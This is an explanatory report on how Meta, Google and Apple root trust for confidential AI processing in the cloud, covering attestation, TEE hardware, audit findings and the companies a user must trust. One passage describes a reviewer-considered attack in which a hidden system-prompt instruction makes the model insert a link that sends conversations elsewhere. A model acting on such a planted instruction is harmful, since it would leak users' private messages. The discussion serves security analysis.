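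Both teams recommended that phones accept only chips that Meta had enrolled. Apple gets the same effect by certifying each of its own servers. Meta instead chose to publish the identities of its authorized machines in an external log, and told both teams that this was sufficient protection. Researchers can search the log for chips with known leaked keys, but the log would protect Ana more directly if her phone refused to connect to unlisted chips. Meta's white paper now gives chip certificates their own section of the log, but its list of the phone's checks does not explicitly include comparing the chip with that section. Meta told Trail of Bits that a future design would let others verify its machines cryptographically, which it said would fully resolve the issue.

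### Dependence on the chip makers

NCC Group's team spent 115 person-days reviewing the service in the first half of 2025 and made 21 findings, of which Meta had fixed 16 by the end of the review. The team judged that Meta's enforceable guarantees depend mainly on AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA Confidential Computing, which are relatively new and "have imperfect track records," and that no design can fully protect against unknown flaws in firmware or hardware. It also found NVIDIA's system less well documented than AMD's. At the time, Meta checked the GPU with NVIDIA software that ultimately relied on NVIDIA's online service.

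Trail of Bits was more optimistic about the approach, and described the problems it found as gaps in implementation rather than fundamental flaws in TEEs. But neither team tested the chips. Trail of Bits did not review AMD's or NVIDIA's firmware or attempt physical attacks, and NCC Group excluded the chip makers' handling of their keys. Their work is good evidence that Meta now uses the hardware more carefully than it did in early 2025, but it provides almost no evidence that the hardware protects the secrets stored in it.

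Meta's written responses in NCC Group's report address the five findings it had not fixed, but not the judgment about AMD and NVIDIA. Meta comes closer to addressing that judgment in its white paper, where it acknowledges that researchers have bypassed TEE protections from the host and says that it therefore uses several layers of defense. It limits what the host can send into a virtual machine, monitors the hosts for signs of tampering, and routes requests so that an attacker who controls one server cannot direct Ana's messages to it. If a vulnerability weakens the guarantees and the chip maker has no fix coming soon, Meta says it will "evaluate disabling" Private Processing and the features that depend on it.

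## How does Google root trust in Titan chips and TPUs?

Google designs the chips that run the models in Private AI Compute, so no outside vendor vouches for them as NVIDIA does for Meta's GPUs. The service, which Google's launch post *Private AI Compute* calls a "secure, fortified space," spans several machines. A Pixel phone first connects to intermediary servers with AMD processors, not directly to a TPU, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported at the launch. A request passes through several such servers on its way to the model and back.

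### The path of a request

Suppose Ana asks her Pixel phone to summarize her emails. The phone sends them through a relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly, which hides her internet address from Google. NCC Group reviewed the service in 2025, and its November report describes the rest of the path. A frontend server accepts the request and passes it to an orchestration server, which picks a TPU server to run the model. The summary returns to the orchestration server and then goes through filters that check it for copyrighted text and violations of Google's policies.

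Everything except the model runs on general-purpose processors, inside SEV-SNP confidential virtual machines. The model runs on the hardened TPU platform, Google's locked-down servers for its own AI chips. In its November 2025 technical brief, Google claims "privacy and security properties comparable to a typical TEE" for this platform. Google does not call the platform a TEE, but its other name for it, the Titanium Intelligence Enclave, includes the word "enclave", a common synonym for TEE.

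### What the hardened TPU platform provides

The platform's root of trust is Titan, the security chip that Apple also relies on in Google's data centers. Titan checks a server's boot process and holds the server's identity key. It leaves the factory with keys that Google uses to attest to the server's software, from the first modifiable code up to the operating system. A server that fails this check gets no credentials for the service. Google describes this check for Private AI Compute's servers in general, but its system diagram labels only the TPU servers with Titan and labels the others with AMD. Google extended its security hardware to TPUs with the sixth generation, Trillium, to meet the needs of Private AI Compute.

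Google does not allow anyone to open a shell on these servers, even in an emergency. A shell is the command line that administrators normally use to inspect or repair a running machine. According to NCC Group, looser rules apply while the service is loading, so that staff can make repairs, but Google says returning to that state requires a fresh installation. NCC Group found the rules reasonable but did not examine how Google enforces them.

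The servers also have an input/output memory management unit (IOMMU), a circuit that limits which parts of memory each attached device can reach. Without it, a network card with malicious firmware could copy Ana's emails directly from memory, even if no one had tampered with the software on the main processor. Google says it also hardens the servers against physical extraction of data.

This approach seems closer to the one Apple uses on its own servers than to AMD's confidential virtual machines. Google removes the administrator's tools and attests to the operating system, so a flaw in that operating system could expose the data on the machine.

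Google has published much less about this platform than AMD has about SEV-SNP. The 2025 brief lists memory encryption among the protections against physical attack, but it doesn't specify whether that covers the TPU's memory, which holds readable data while the model works on Ana's emails. It also doesn't explain how a TPU proves its identity to the server around it, whether the direct links between TPUs are encrypted, or which physical attacks the hardening can withstand. Meta, by contrast, states that data in the H100's memory is unencrypted and explains why it accepts this. Researchers have published no attack on the TPU platform, but they have little description of it to work from.

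### Keystore and Borg Prime

WhatsApp checks AMD's signature on the phone. In the design that NCC Group reviewed, Ana's Pixel relied instead on a public key that Google had built into the phone's software or configuration. Two internal Google services, Keystore and Borg Prime, control the matching private key. Keystore stores cryptographic keys and uses them for programs that have permission. Borg Prime coordinates all the tasks that run in Google's network and determines which servers get that permission.

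1. The frontend server starts in a confidential virtual machine and obtains an attestation report from its AMD processor.
2. Borg Prime checks the report. If the processor is genuine and the software is approved, it gives the server a signed token, which is valid for a limited time.
3. Ana's phone connects and encrypts her emails so that only a server with the use of the private key can read them.
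4. The frontend server presents its token to Keystore, which performs the necessary decryption for it. The private key itself stays in Keystore.

Both sides also generate new temporary keys for each connection, so someone who recorded Ana's traffic and obtained the long-lived key a year later still couldn't read her emails.

The servers behind the frontend identify one another in a similar way, but without Keystore. Each generates its own pair of keys at start-up and gets a token from Borg Prime confirming that the public key belongs to a protected machine with a particular program. Before two servers exchange data, each checks the other's token. To do this, they need the correct time and Borg Prime's root public key, which another Google service distributes. A server with a slow clock might accept an expired token, so Google protects its time signals cryptographically.

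Ana's phone never receives the hardware evidence. AMD's processor signs a report about the frontend server, and Titan's keys support the attestation of the TPU server, but only Google's own systems check either one. The phone can tell that Keystore used the key, but not whether Borg Prime checked the report properly or whether a report existed. Google could therefore deceive Ana about a server without a valid report. To deceive a WhatsApp user about a server, Meta would need AMD's help or a signing key extracted from an AMD chip.

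If AMD fixes a serious flaw, Google can raise the minimum patch level centrally, whereas Meta has to update the app on users' phones. The drawback is that Google could lower the minimum just as quickly, and users' phones would not detect the change.

### Where data could escape

NCC Group identified three components that could let user data out, and concluded that data could escape only if at least one of them allowed it:

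| Component | Its job | How it could expose data |
|---|---|---|
| Borg Prime | Checks attestation reports and issues tokens | By authorizing a modified server that sends copies elsewhere |
| Keystore | Holds the private key that the phone relies on | By decrypting for a server without a proper token |
| TPU hardware | Runs the model on readable data | By copying the data during processing |

Google manages each component under separate procedures meant to stop any single employee from subverting it. NCC Group judged that users get a high level of protection from malicious insiders, including an administrator who controls the hypervisor on any number of servers. But user data could still reach outsiders if Google "as a whole organization" decided to allow it. The only remaining protection would then be the relay, which makes a particular person's requests harder to pick out.

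NCC Group considers this power unavoidable, because whoever builds the chip that processes readable data can always add a hidden way to leak it. In theory, two cryptographic techniques could avoid the problem. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, and multi-party computation splits a task among several companies so that none sees the data unless enough of them collude. Both can handle simple jobs such as producing digital signatures, but running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation. NCC Group knew of no commercially reasonable protection that Google had left out.

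The argument is sound for the TPU, but it doesn't fully justify how Google handles the stages before it. In NCC Group's example of misuse, Borg Prime issues a false token to a modified frontend server, without any tampering with chips. If Ana's phone had checked AMD's signature and compared the measurement with a public log, it could have detected the modified server. The phone would still have depended on Google for everything about the TPU, but misuse there might require changing hardware or the software on the TPU servers, which would probably involve more people than issuing a token.

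### What NCC Group examined

Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review: 21 on the overall architecture, 64 on selected components and 15 on the public report. They considered the hardened TPU platform as part of the architecture but did not examine it in detail. Google excluded the SEV-SNP platform and the phone apps from the review. The favorable conclusion about insiders therefore rests on the design and some of the software, and assumes that the AMD and Google hardware works as intended.

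NCC Group reported 11 findings, three rated medium and the rest lower. Two of the medium findings would let an attacker overload a server. The third concerns timing. Before a phone sends a request, it authenticates to a separate Google server, which gives it an anonymous token. If only one person were using the service at that moment, someone at Google could match the authentication to the request that followed. An unusually large request could also be linked to the person who sent it. NCC Group called timing attacks the most prominent privacy risk in the system, because a lone insider might be able to carry one out with little chance of detection. Google replied that the service has so many users at once that their traffic hides individual requests, and NCC Group understood that a further mitigation was in development.

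NCC Group also made a less prominent observation that bears more directly on the root of trust. In the open-source library that sets up the phone's connection, a function checks whether the connection belongs to the machine that passed attestation. The function reported success even if no attestation had succeeded, because it then had nothing to check. NCC Group found no way to trigger this and called the function "a bit fragile," but a security check should fail when its evidence is missing.

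Google's transparency log was still incomplete. Anyone could see the hashes of Google's server programs, but auditors needed access to Google's internal systems to check that they were the right programs. Google's instructions also didn't explain how auditors should validate the keys that sign approved software, so a release signed with an attacker's key would have passed. NCC Group could not determine whether the log covered all the configuration files that affect security. In Meta's system, an unmeasured configuration file could be used to run unapproved code.

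NCC Group could not independently verify several of Google's claims. When a program crashes, it can save a copy of its memory, called a core dump, which might contain user data. Google had turned off core dumps for the three programs that it said handle raw user data, and demonstrated this by crashing them during a shared-screen session. NCC Group could not run the test itself or confirm that no other program received the data. Developers could still see a crashed program's error messages. Google says it removes everything except fixed text from these messages whenever a program is handling user data, but acknowledges that this step could have bugs.

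The consultants also looked briefly at more than 370 internal services that the servers are allowed to contact and found few obvious privacy problems. However, the list of permitted services mainly guards against accidents, because a malicious program could ignore it.

### What changed in September 2026

At the launch, Google promised to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence for themselves. It published an updated technical brief in September 2026, when it announced a new memory feature in Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026). According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, Google also published a tamper-proof record of its server software and the results of an independent audit. The main differences from the 2025 design are these:

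| | November 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the phone checks | Whether the server has the use of a key that Google controls | Devices "will be able to verify" that the software is authentic and unaltered |
| Public record | Hashes of server programs | A tamper-proof record of the server software |
| Outside scrutiny | Auditors to whom Google grants internal access | An open invitation to examine the design, security proofs and verification protocols |
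| Stored user data | None after a task ends | Planned encrypted storage, with the keys on users' devices |

The most important change is that Ana's phone would no longer have to accept Borg Prime's decision without evidence, which would make a secretly modified frontend server much harder to hide. How much harder depends on what the phone checks. If it checks AMD's signature directly, Google would need AMD's help to fake a server, as Meta would. If it checks a statement that Google signs after examining AMD's report, Google could still sign a false statement, although a public record might make this easier to discover. Pogorelec describes the new check only in general terms, and as something devices will be able to do, so it may not have reached users' phones by then.

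For the TPU servers, even a complete check on the phone would still depend on trusting Google, because Titan is Google's own chip. Ana would be in much the same position with Apple's own servers. The new audit could provide independent evidence about the TPU platform if it covered the hardware, but Pogorelec doesn't identify the auditor or describe the scope.

The memory feature would make the protection of running servers more important. Until now, Private AI Compute has erased all context at the end of each task, which limits how useful an assistant can be. Google plans to give each user an encrypted database whose keys exist only on the user's devices. When a task requires this data, the device opens an encrypted channel to a protected server. The server temporarily decrypts the data in isolated memory, answers the request, adds any new information and encrypts everything again. Google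 gives the example of someone looking at assembly instructions through smart glasses and later opening them on a laptop, but this illustrates what the design allows and is not an existing product.

The keys on Ana's phone protect her data only while it is not in use. A thief who copied the databases couldn't read them, but an attacker who had broken into the protected server could wait for her phone to unlock her data. The attacker might then see months of accumulated context, rather than the single request that would have been there previously.

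### TPU 8tx

On November 9, 2026, Google announced TPU 8tx, a system that relies on AMD hardware for part of its protection. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) presents it as one of four TPU systems that Google had introduced within a year. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*, TPU 8tx uses the same AI chip as TPU 8t, which Google announced in April, but its host processor is an AMD EPYC instead of Google's Axion.

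The host processor coordinates the TPUs' work and prepares all their data. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* describes how AMD's memory protection extends from the host to the TPUs. The system checks each TPU's identity and security settings before giving it direct access to protected memory. Prompts, intermediate results and the model itself stay encrypted in the host's memory and on their way to the TPU. The hardware isolates this data while the TPU is working.

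Earlier cloud TPUs lacked this connection. As of November, customers could not attach a TPU to a confidential virtual machine, according to Google documentation cited by TechRadar. A bank, for example, could process its data on a TPU only outside the virtual machine's protection. *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (Gibson, 2026) quotes Mark Lohmeyer, who runs Google Cloud's AI infrastructure, as saying that TPU 8tx brings "hardware-enforced confidential computing to cloud TPUs for the first time."

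Lohmeyer was talking about TPUs that customers rent, so his statement doesn't contradict Google's earlier claims about the hardened platform it uses for its own service. But it is a reason to read the phrase "comparable to a typical TEE" literally. The hardened platform may give similar protection in practice, but Google did not describe it as protecting data on a TPU from a hostile host.

TPU 8tx pairs AMD host processors with Google's TPUs, much as Meta pairs AMD processors with NVIDIA GPUs, and it raises some of the same questions. AMD says that the host's memory and data in transit are encrypted, but says only that data in use on the TPU is isolated, so the TPU's own memory may well be unencrypted. Google has not published important details of the security design. It plans to let selected customers install TPU 8tx in their own data centers, and Lohmeyer has argued that the technology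 reduces the risk from people with physical access there. This use is demanding because the host relies on AMD's protection, and AMD excludes active physical tampering from its threat model.

Google hasn't explained why it chose AMD over Axion. TechRadar points out that Google's existing confidential virtual machines all run on AMD or Intel processors, and that Google's security experts have closely reviewed the firmware of AMD's security processor. Google would have had to qualify new hardware before building equivalent protection on Axion.

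Private AI Compute is not known to use TPU 8tx. AMD and Google aim TPU 8tx at companies and governments with sensitive data, and Tom's Hardware listed it as "coming soon," without a price or shipping date. If Google moved Private AI Compute to TPU 8tx, an AMD signature could cover the frontend and the host of the TPU servers, and Ana's phone could in principle check both, although the TPU itself would still be Google's.

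## What replaces the Secure Enclave when Apple's service runs on Google Cloud?

If Ana asks Siri to find a canceled flight in her email and rearrange that week's appointments, her iPhone may send the request to a server with no Apple chip. On Apple's own servers, the Secure Enclave signs the measurements and protects the keys that decrypt requests. In Google's data centers, Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan chip provide the signed evidence, and a separate virtual machine holds the keys.

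### Which requests go to Google's data centers

Apple introduced five AI models in June 2026, two for its devices and three for its servers. AFM 3 Cloud, the general-purpose server model, and ADM 3 Cloud, which generates and edits images, both run on Apple silicon. Only AFM 3 Cloud Pro runs on NVIDIA GPUs in Google Cloud. Apple built it for complex reasoning and agent tasks, in which the model operates other software for the user. A plain summary of Ana's email should therefore stay on Apple's own servers. In Apple's tests, overall satisfaction was higher with the Pro model's answers than with AFM 3 Cloud's, by about 10% for text and about 14% for questions about images.

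A program called the System Orchestrator picks the model for each request, based on the request's complexity and how much personal context it needs. Apple executives described it to reporters in June, according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). Craig Federighi, who runs Apple's software engineering, said Apple doesn't use the models Google offers its customers or the systems Google runs them on.

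Ana gets more warning when her request goes to Google Cloud than when it goes to Apple's own servers. *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (Christoffel, 2026) reported on July 6 that iOS 26 and iOS 27 ask for permission before sending data to Google Cloud, and that the change had already reached some iOS 26 apps. But a permission prompt is not evidence of where a particular request went. A developer asked what attestation would show this in a post on Apple's developer forum, *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, and at first got no reply.

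### How Intel TDX differs from SEV-SNP

Intel TDX does much the same job as AMD's SEV-SNP, and its reports have the same 64 free bytes.

On an AMD server, a small separate processor manages the confidential virtual machines. Intel instead uses the TDX Module, an Intel-signed program that runs on the main processor cores in a mode the hypervisor can't enter. The module controls the tables that map a protected virtual machine's private memory, so the hypervisor has to go through it to give the machine another page of memory.

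AMD's launch measurement can't change once the virtual machine starts, which is why Meta puts a hash of later packages in the report's free field. TDX also has a launch measurement, but it adds four registers for whatever the virtual machine loads afterwards. Software inside the machine can't overwrite a register, only extend it:

new value = SHA-384(old value, hash of the newly loaded item)

An intruder who arrives later can add entries but can't remove earlier ones. The record is complete only if the code that was already running recorded everything it loaded.

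AMD's Secure Processor signs its reports directly, while an Intel processor first produces a report that only the same machine can check. A small protected program called the Quoting Enclave then checks that report and signs a version that outsiders can verify, using a key that traces back to Intel. The Quoting Enclave runs inside SGX, Intel's older technology for isolating a single program, so an attacker who extracts its signing key from SGX can forge TDX reports.

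Apple did not explain in June why it chose Intel processors. One practical difference between Intel and AMD machines is how Google Cloud attests them. According to its documentation, the attestation service relies on the TDX Module for Intel machines. For AMD's SEV, the predecessor of SEV-SNP, it relies on a virtual security chip implemented in software.

### What each chip's signature covers

Google's side of the arrangement comes from Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*. Together with what the chips generally report, it gives this division of labor:

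| Chip | What its evidence covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Intel processor with TDX | A genuine Intel processor, its patch level, the TDX Module and the software in the virtual machine | The host's operating system and the GPU's firmware |
| NVIDIA Blackwell GPU | A genuine NVIDIA GPU, its firmware and its security settings | The software that sends it data |
| Google Titan | The server's boot process and hardware platform | What happens to data inside the processor and the GPU |

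The processor's and GPU's attestation reports have to be tied together, because two valid reports could otherwise come from different machines. *Challenging the Boundaries of CC*, by the security firm CENSUS, describes a test of an earlier combination on Google Cloud, TDX processors with H100 GPUs. CENSUS validated the processor with Intel's attestation service and the GPU with NVIDIA's. In WhatsApp's system, the virtual machine checks its own GPU before accepting any requests. Apple has not said whether its servers do the same or whether the phone checks both reports.

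The GPU itself works on readable data, so NVIDIA goes too far in claiming that its technology prevents anyone, including the people who built the system, from looking at users' conversations.

### Two independent roots of trust

For any component an attacker could use to extract user data, Apple requires software attestation to rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. It has not said which roots cover which component. One plausible pair for the software in a confidential virtual machine is Intel and Titan. Intel's report would cover that software directly, while Titan's evidence would cover the host, and the host could record which virtual machine it started.

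An attacker who extracted a signing key from an Intel server, as researchers have done with AMD's Milan chips, could use a laptop to sign a report that Apple's approved software is running inside TDX. The signature would be valid, so a phone that relied on Intel alone would encrypt its user's request to the laptop. Apple's rule also requires evidence that traces back to a Titan chip in Apple's part of Google's fleet, which the laptop lacks. Likewise, a Google employee who managed to produce false Titan evidence for a modified server would still need a matching report from Intel.

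The attacker might instead try to supply the missing evidence from a properly run server. To prevent this, the phone or someone acting for it must confirm that both statements came from the same machine. The second signature that Rezabek and colleagues proposed allows this check, but Apple has not published its own method.

GPU firmware is a harder case because the GPU measures its own firmware and signs the result with an NVIDIA key. It isn't obvious how another company's chip could check that measurement independently. Apple's rule should cover this firmware, since a malicious version could copy Ana's data, but Apple hasn't named the second root of trust.

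In *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time*, the trade publication InfoQ interprets the rule to mean that compromising Intel, NVIDIA or Google alone would not break the chain of verification. Apple's wording is narrower and covers only attestation of software. InfoQ's interpretation is reasonable for forged statements, but it does not extend to the confidentiality of the data.

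Ana's request is readable inside both the Intel processor and the NVIDIA GPU. A design flaw in the GPU could leak the request even while the server ran exactly the software that Apple approved. Intel's report, NVIDIA's report and Titan's evidence would all be accurate, and Ana's phone would correctly accept them as genuine. Another signature would not help, because it would only confirm again that the server was running the approved software. One faulty chip among those that handle readable data is therefore enough for a leak, even though an attacker would have to defeat two roots of trust to forge the evidence.

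### The host is part of the trusted computing base

Intel designed TDX so that customers would not have to trust the host, meaning the firmware, hypervisor and operating system beneath the virtual machine. Apple still includes the host in the trusted computing base, mainly because an administrator with ordinary host access could install software that measures side channels.

Apple therefore applies the rules for its own servers to the host in Google's data centers. The host's software must be open to inspection, and nobody may have privileged access while it runs. An attacker would then have to break into the host to measure side channels from it, because there should be no administrator account to log in with. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports that Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, described the result as an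 environment with attestation for both the guest and the host. Attesting the host requires Titan, because neither Intel's report nor NVIDIA's identifies the host's operating system.

The Google Cloud version has a larger trusted computing base, which usually weakens security because more code has to be correct. But Apple also keeps TDX, so an attacker who takes over the host would still have to get past the virtual machine's memory encryption. Apple's own servers lack this barrier because they don't separate guest from host. The Google Cloud version also depends on hardware and firmware from more companies, and Apple can't fix a flaw in an Intel processor itself.

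Apple and Google jointly developed an open-source host stack so that outsiders could inspect this software. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla say the companies built it specifically for Private Cloud Compute. Google mentioned the stack again two weeks later in *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026), but neither post names a repository. Apple has also promised to publish all the compiled programs, so researchers could examine what runs even if they couldn't rebuild it from source.

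### A separate virtual machine for the keys

On Google Cloud, Apple keeps the attested private keys, which decrypt users' requests, in a dedicated confidential virtual machine, isolated from external inputs.

The isolation matters because the software that first reads a request is the most exposed to attack. Suppose a malformed request lets an intruder take over the virtual machine that runs the AI model. If the private key were in that machine's memory, the intruder could copy it to another computer and use it there long after Apple had fixed the bug. With the key in another virtual machine, the intruder might still be able to request decryption while in control of the server, but could not copy the key.

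This separation is weaker than the one on Apple's chips, because the virtual machine that holds the keys, unlike the Secure Enclave, has no processor of its own. It presumably keeps them in memory that TDX encrypts. If it shares a server with the AI model's virtual machine, a serious flaw in TDX could expose both. Apple has not explained what replaces the storage keys that the Secure Enclave renews at every restart.

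### Critics and Apple's answer

flyingpenguin's blog post *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* mainly objects to the absence of Apple's own security chip. It argues that Apple moved its most capable model to other companies' hardware and then repeated the same privacy promise. It also objects that outsiders can't rebuild the software from source to confirm that it matches what runs on the servers, and that Apple launched before all the protections were in place.

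The post is only partly right to cite Trail of Bits' review of WhatsApp as a warning about "the same stack." Meta uses AMD processors, and the serious problems were mainly in how Meta used the chips. They are still a fair warning for Apple, which also had to write new code to check and combine evidence from other companies' hardware.

Apple says the replacement hardware meets the same requirements. Apple's devices will accept only software that Apple has approved. The company also promises outside researchers access to live servers in research mode, which could let them test real hardware instead of a virtual Secure Enclave.

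Krstić gave a fuller answer at the Confidential Computing Summit in San Francisco in June, where he proposed four levels of security for cloud AI. Converge Digest summarizes them:

- Level 0 relies on the operator's policies.
- Level 1 adds measured start-up, closed environments for running the model and logs that resist tampering.
- Level 2 adds public verification, anonymous access and protection against singling out a user.
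- Level 3 adds defenses against advanced side-channel attacks and compromised hardware supply chains.

According to the Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Computing Summit 2026* (2026), Krstić argued that most services in use today reach Level 1 at best. He also said that dividing control among several vendors reduces how much users must trust even the hardware supplier. That is true of the supplier's signatures, but much less so of its chips when they handle readable data. The scale is Apple's own, and its top level closely matches the extra protections Apple had just announced for Google Cloud.

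Using other companies' chips could even make it harder for Apple to deceive its users, because Apple can't produce Intel's or NVIDIA's signatures by itself. As with Google's planned check on users' devices, Ana gets the full benefit only if her phone validates the chip makers' signatures itself instead of accepting an Apple certificate.

Another critic, the systems architect Jonathan Sandhu, asks what would happen if a government ordered Google to hand over data. InfoQ quotes him as saying that Apple has fought such demands in court and that Google has a different history. Google could hand over the encrypted traffic, which should be unreadable. If it changed the host's software, the measurements should change too, and the rule of two roots guards against false evidence from Titan. Physical tampering is harder to rule out, since Google houses the machines and Intel excludes such attacks from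 its threat model.

### After the summer preview

Apple said in June that the Google Cloud servers would gradually get the full set of protections over the summer. It didn't say which protections were missing at first, and some iOS 26 apps could already use the servers by early July. People who agreed to the pop-up then may have had less protection than Apple describes for the finished system. Apple does not appear to have announced since that the work is complete.

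The promised update to the Security Guide could explain which roots of trust Apple pairs, how it ties their attestations to one machine and what the phone checks itself. In the August version archived by ConductAtlas, the chapter on the hardware root of trust covers "custom-built server hardware," which fits Apple's own machines.

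## Whom must a user trust in each design?

In each of these services, a user has to trust at least one company that could read the user's data if it chose to. The designs differ in the number of such companies and in whether one of them could act alone and without leaving a trace.

The table treats each company as a single actor, because a whole company has far more power than one dishonest employee. A chip's signing key should never leave the chip, so the row on attestation keys lists the companies that certify those keys. The Google column describes the version of Private AI Compute that NCC Group reviewed in 2025.

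| | Apple on Apple silicon | Apple on Google Cloud | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Apple | Intel, NVIDIA, Google (Titan) | AMD, NVIDIA | Google (TPU, Titan), AMD |
| Firmware signer | Apple | Intel, NVIDIA, Google | AMD, NVIDIA | Google, AMD |
| Holder of the attestation keys | Apple | Intel, NVIDIA, Google | AMD, NVIDIA | Google, AMD |
| Chip manufacturer | Contractor | Intel, contractors | Contractors | Contractors |
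| Service operator | Apple | Apple, on machines that Google runs | Meta | Google |
| Owner of the building | Apple or a co-location firm | Google | Meta | Google |
| Approver of software | Apple | Apple | Meta (Cloudflare signs the log entries) | Google |
| Could expose data alone, in secret | Apple, contractor | Intel, NVIDIA, contractors; also Apple, if phones accept its word for the chip makers' signatures | AMD, NVIDIA, contractors | Google, AMD, contractors |
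| Could expose data alone, but only by logging the software | Apple | Apple | Meta | Google, once outsiders can check its log |
| Would need a partner | Co-location firm seeking a chosen person's data | Google | Meta, to act in secret | Cloudflare or Fastly, which run the relays |

Manufacturers are in the table because they turn the design into a physical chip. According to Apple, the Boot ROM goes into the chip during fabrication, so every later check relies on code that the factory put there. Apple, AMD and NVIDIA have no chip factories and hire the Taiwanese company TSMC. To misuse its position, a manufacturer would have to alter a design without the customer noticing, then get data out of a building it doesn't control. This is possible in principle but much harder than anything the operator would have to do.

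Apple doesn't own every building that houses its servers. EY's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) names three co-location firms, Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, that provide physical security.

The table leaves out the software on Ana's phone, which she has to trust in all four cases. A malicious version could send her messages elsewhere before any server was verified. Bakos Lang and colleagues describe a doctored WhatsApp app that presses the summary button by itself. WhatsApp's source code isn't public, but Meta considers the app open to inspection because anyone can reverse-engineer the finished program. The reviewers say that checking the app's behavior this way would take significant work. The risk predates Private Processing, since the same app could also defeat WhatsApp's ordinary encryption. Apple's and Google's phone software gives those companies similar power, so the table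 shows only the additional trust that the cloud services require.

### Why the hardware's maker is always on the list

Whoever builds a chip that processes readable data can add a hidden channel that copies the data out. NCC Group made this point about TPUs in its report for Google, and it applies to all four cases. The makers have this power "whether they want it or not," so a promise not to use it doesn't remove it. Attestation doesn't rule out a hidden channel either, because the chip that signs the statement may be the one that contains it.

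With fully homomorphic encryption, a user would not have to trust the server's chip to keep data secret, because the server would compute on encrypted data and only the user's phone could decrypt the answer. A hidden channel in the chip could then leak only encrypted data.

Multi-party computation splits the data among companies instead. To hide the number 42, for example, the phone could send one company a random number below 1,000, say 913, and send another company 129. The two shares add up to 1,042, and dropping the thousands leaves 42, but either share alone looks random. The companies can add hidden numbers by each adding its own shares. To multiply them, they generally have to exchange messages, and a language model performs an enormous number of multiplications.

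Both techniques are too slow. If a protected digital signature took one second, Ana would wait between 12 days and 32 years for an answer from the model, assuming the answer took millions to billions of times longer, in line with NCC Group's estimate of the extra computation. Trail of Bits also concluded in 2024 that homomorphic encryption was too slow for Apple's purposes, and hoped Apple would adopt it once it was fast enough.

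The argument is convincing for current technology, but it covers only hardware that handles readable data, so it gives Ana no reason to accept a dishonest relay or a dishonest approver of software. It also doesn't require the hardware's maker and the service's operator to be the same company. With multi-party computation, Ana would no longer depend on any single company's honesty, but she would still need enough of the companies not to collude. If they all bought processors from the same supplier, that supplier might be able to see every share of her data.

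### The case for one company

Apple fills nearly every role in the table when its cloud runs on its own silicon. Ana already relies on Apple for her phone, so the cloud service adds few companies she has to trust. No outside supplier can leak a signing key or delay a firmware fix. Apple's engineers also don't have to combine evidence from several vendors. Meta got this step wrong at first, when its virtual machines switched on NVIDIA's protections without checking the GPU's report.

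NCC Group similarly reasons that letting Google's own Borg Prime service approve the servers adds no new company that could expose data, because Google could already extract data through the TPU. This arrangement also lets Google rely on its existing internal security procedures.

This position relies entirely on internal safeguards, which is its weakness. Apple rules out privileged access even for staff dealing with a severe outage, but the company could still build a server that allows it. The safeguards would fail if the people who control the design, the certificates and the software all agreed, or were ordered, to break them.

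### The case for separating the roles

Meta can't produce AMD's signature, so it can't fake a server that passes the phone's check on its own. The goal, according to Bakos Lang and colleagues, is that Meta would have to collude with another company to break the service's promises. In its threat model, Meta likewise treats its own insiders and its suppliers as separate threats.

The separation also restricts the chip makers. NVIDIA could build a hidden channel into a GPU, but in WhatsApp's system that GPU is in Meta's building and on Meta's network, so the stolen data would have to leave through equipment that Meta controls and monitors. Google owns both its TPUs and the network, so it faces no such obstacle. The entries for AMD, Intel and NVIDIA in the "alone, in secret" row are therefore less alarming than those for Apple and Google.

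Moving a single task to another company can reduce how much a user must trust the operator. Meta originally supplied the public keys that phones use to encrypt requests to its gateway. It could have given Ana a key that nobody else had and recognized her requests by it, even though a relay hid her internet address. NCC Group rated this among the most serious problems it found. Phones now get the keys from Fastly, so Meta would need Fastly's help to single her out this way.

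However, Fastly also runs the relay, so one partner could provide both the special key and Ana's address. Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that Fastly and Cloudflare have contracts with Meta, not with WhatsApp's users. The damage to their reputations if anyone found out deters them from colluding. NCC Group's report for Google lists the relay firms' contracts among the obstacles to unmasking users, but a contract with Google offers little protection if Google itself asks the firms to help unmask someone.

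Meta could also copy users' messages undetected with help from either AMD or Cloudflare. AMD could certify a false key, but Cloudflare, which works for Meta, could help more simply. It could sign the measurement of a program that copies messages without publishing the entry in the log. The program would run on a genuine AMD chip and get a genuine report without AMD knowing about the scheme, and a user's phone would accept Cloudflare's signature as proof that the program was in the log. Users must therefore trust both companies to refuse to help Meta.

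Some of what Meta logs is also hard for outsiders to judge, because its white paper still classes the AI models and the system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model, as private. Bakos Lang and colleagues considered an attack in which Meta adds an instruction to put a link in the summary, and tapping the link sends the conversation elsewhere. They dismissed the attack because the change would show up in the attestation. That seems too confident for a private prompt, because outsiders would see a new hash but not the new instruction. The reviewers also suggested a good remedy, which is to deposit the private files with an outside party that could later show exactly what the servers had been running.

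### The arithmetic of combined trust

Probability makes the disagreement easier to see. Let p1, p2 and so on be the chance that each company exposes data over some period, and suppose for now that the companies fail independently. If any one of n companies can expose the data, the overall risk is

1 - (1 - p1)(1 - p2)...(1 - pn)

If two companies must fail together, the risk is

p1 × p2

Nobody has measured how likely each company is to fail, so this example assumes a 1% chance for each, independent of the others. If any one of three companies can expose the data alone, the risk is 1 - 0.99³, or about 3%. If two companies must both fail before the data is exposed, the risk is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%.

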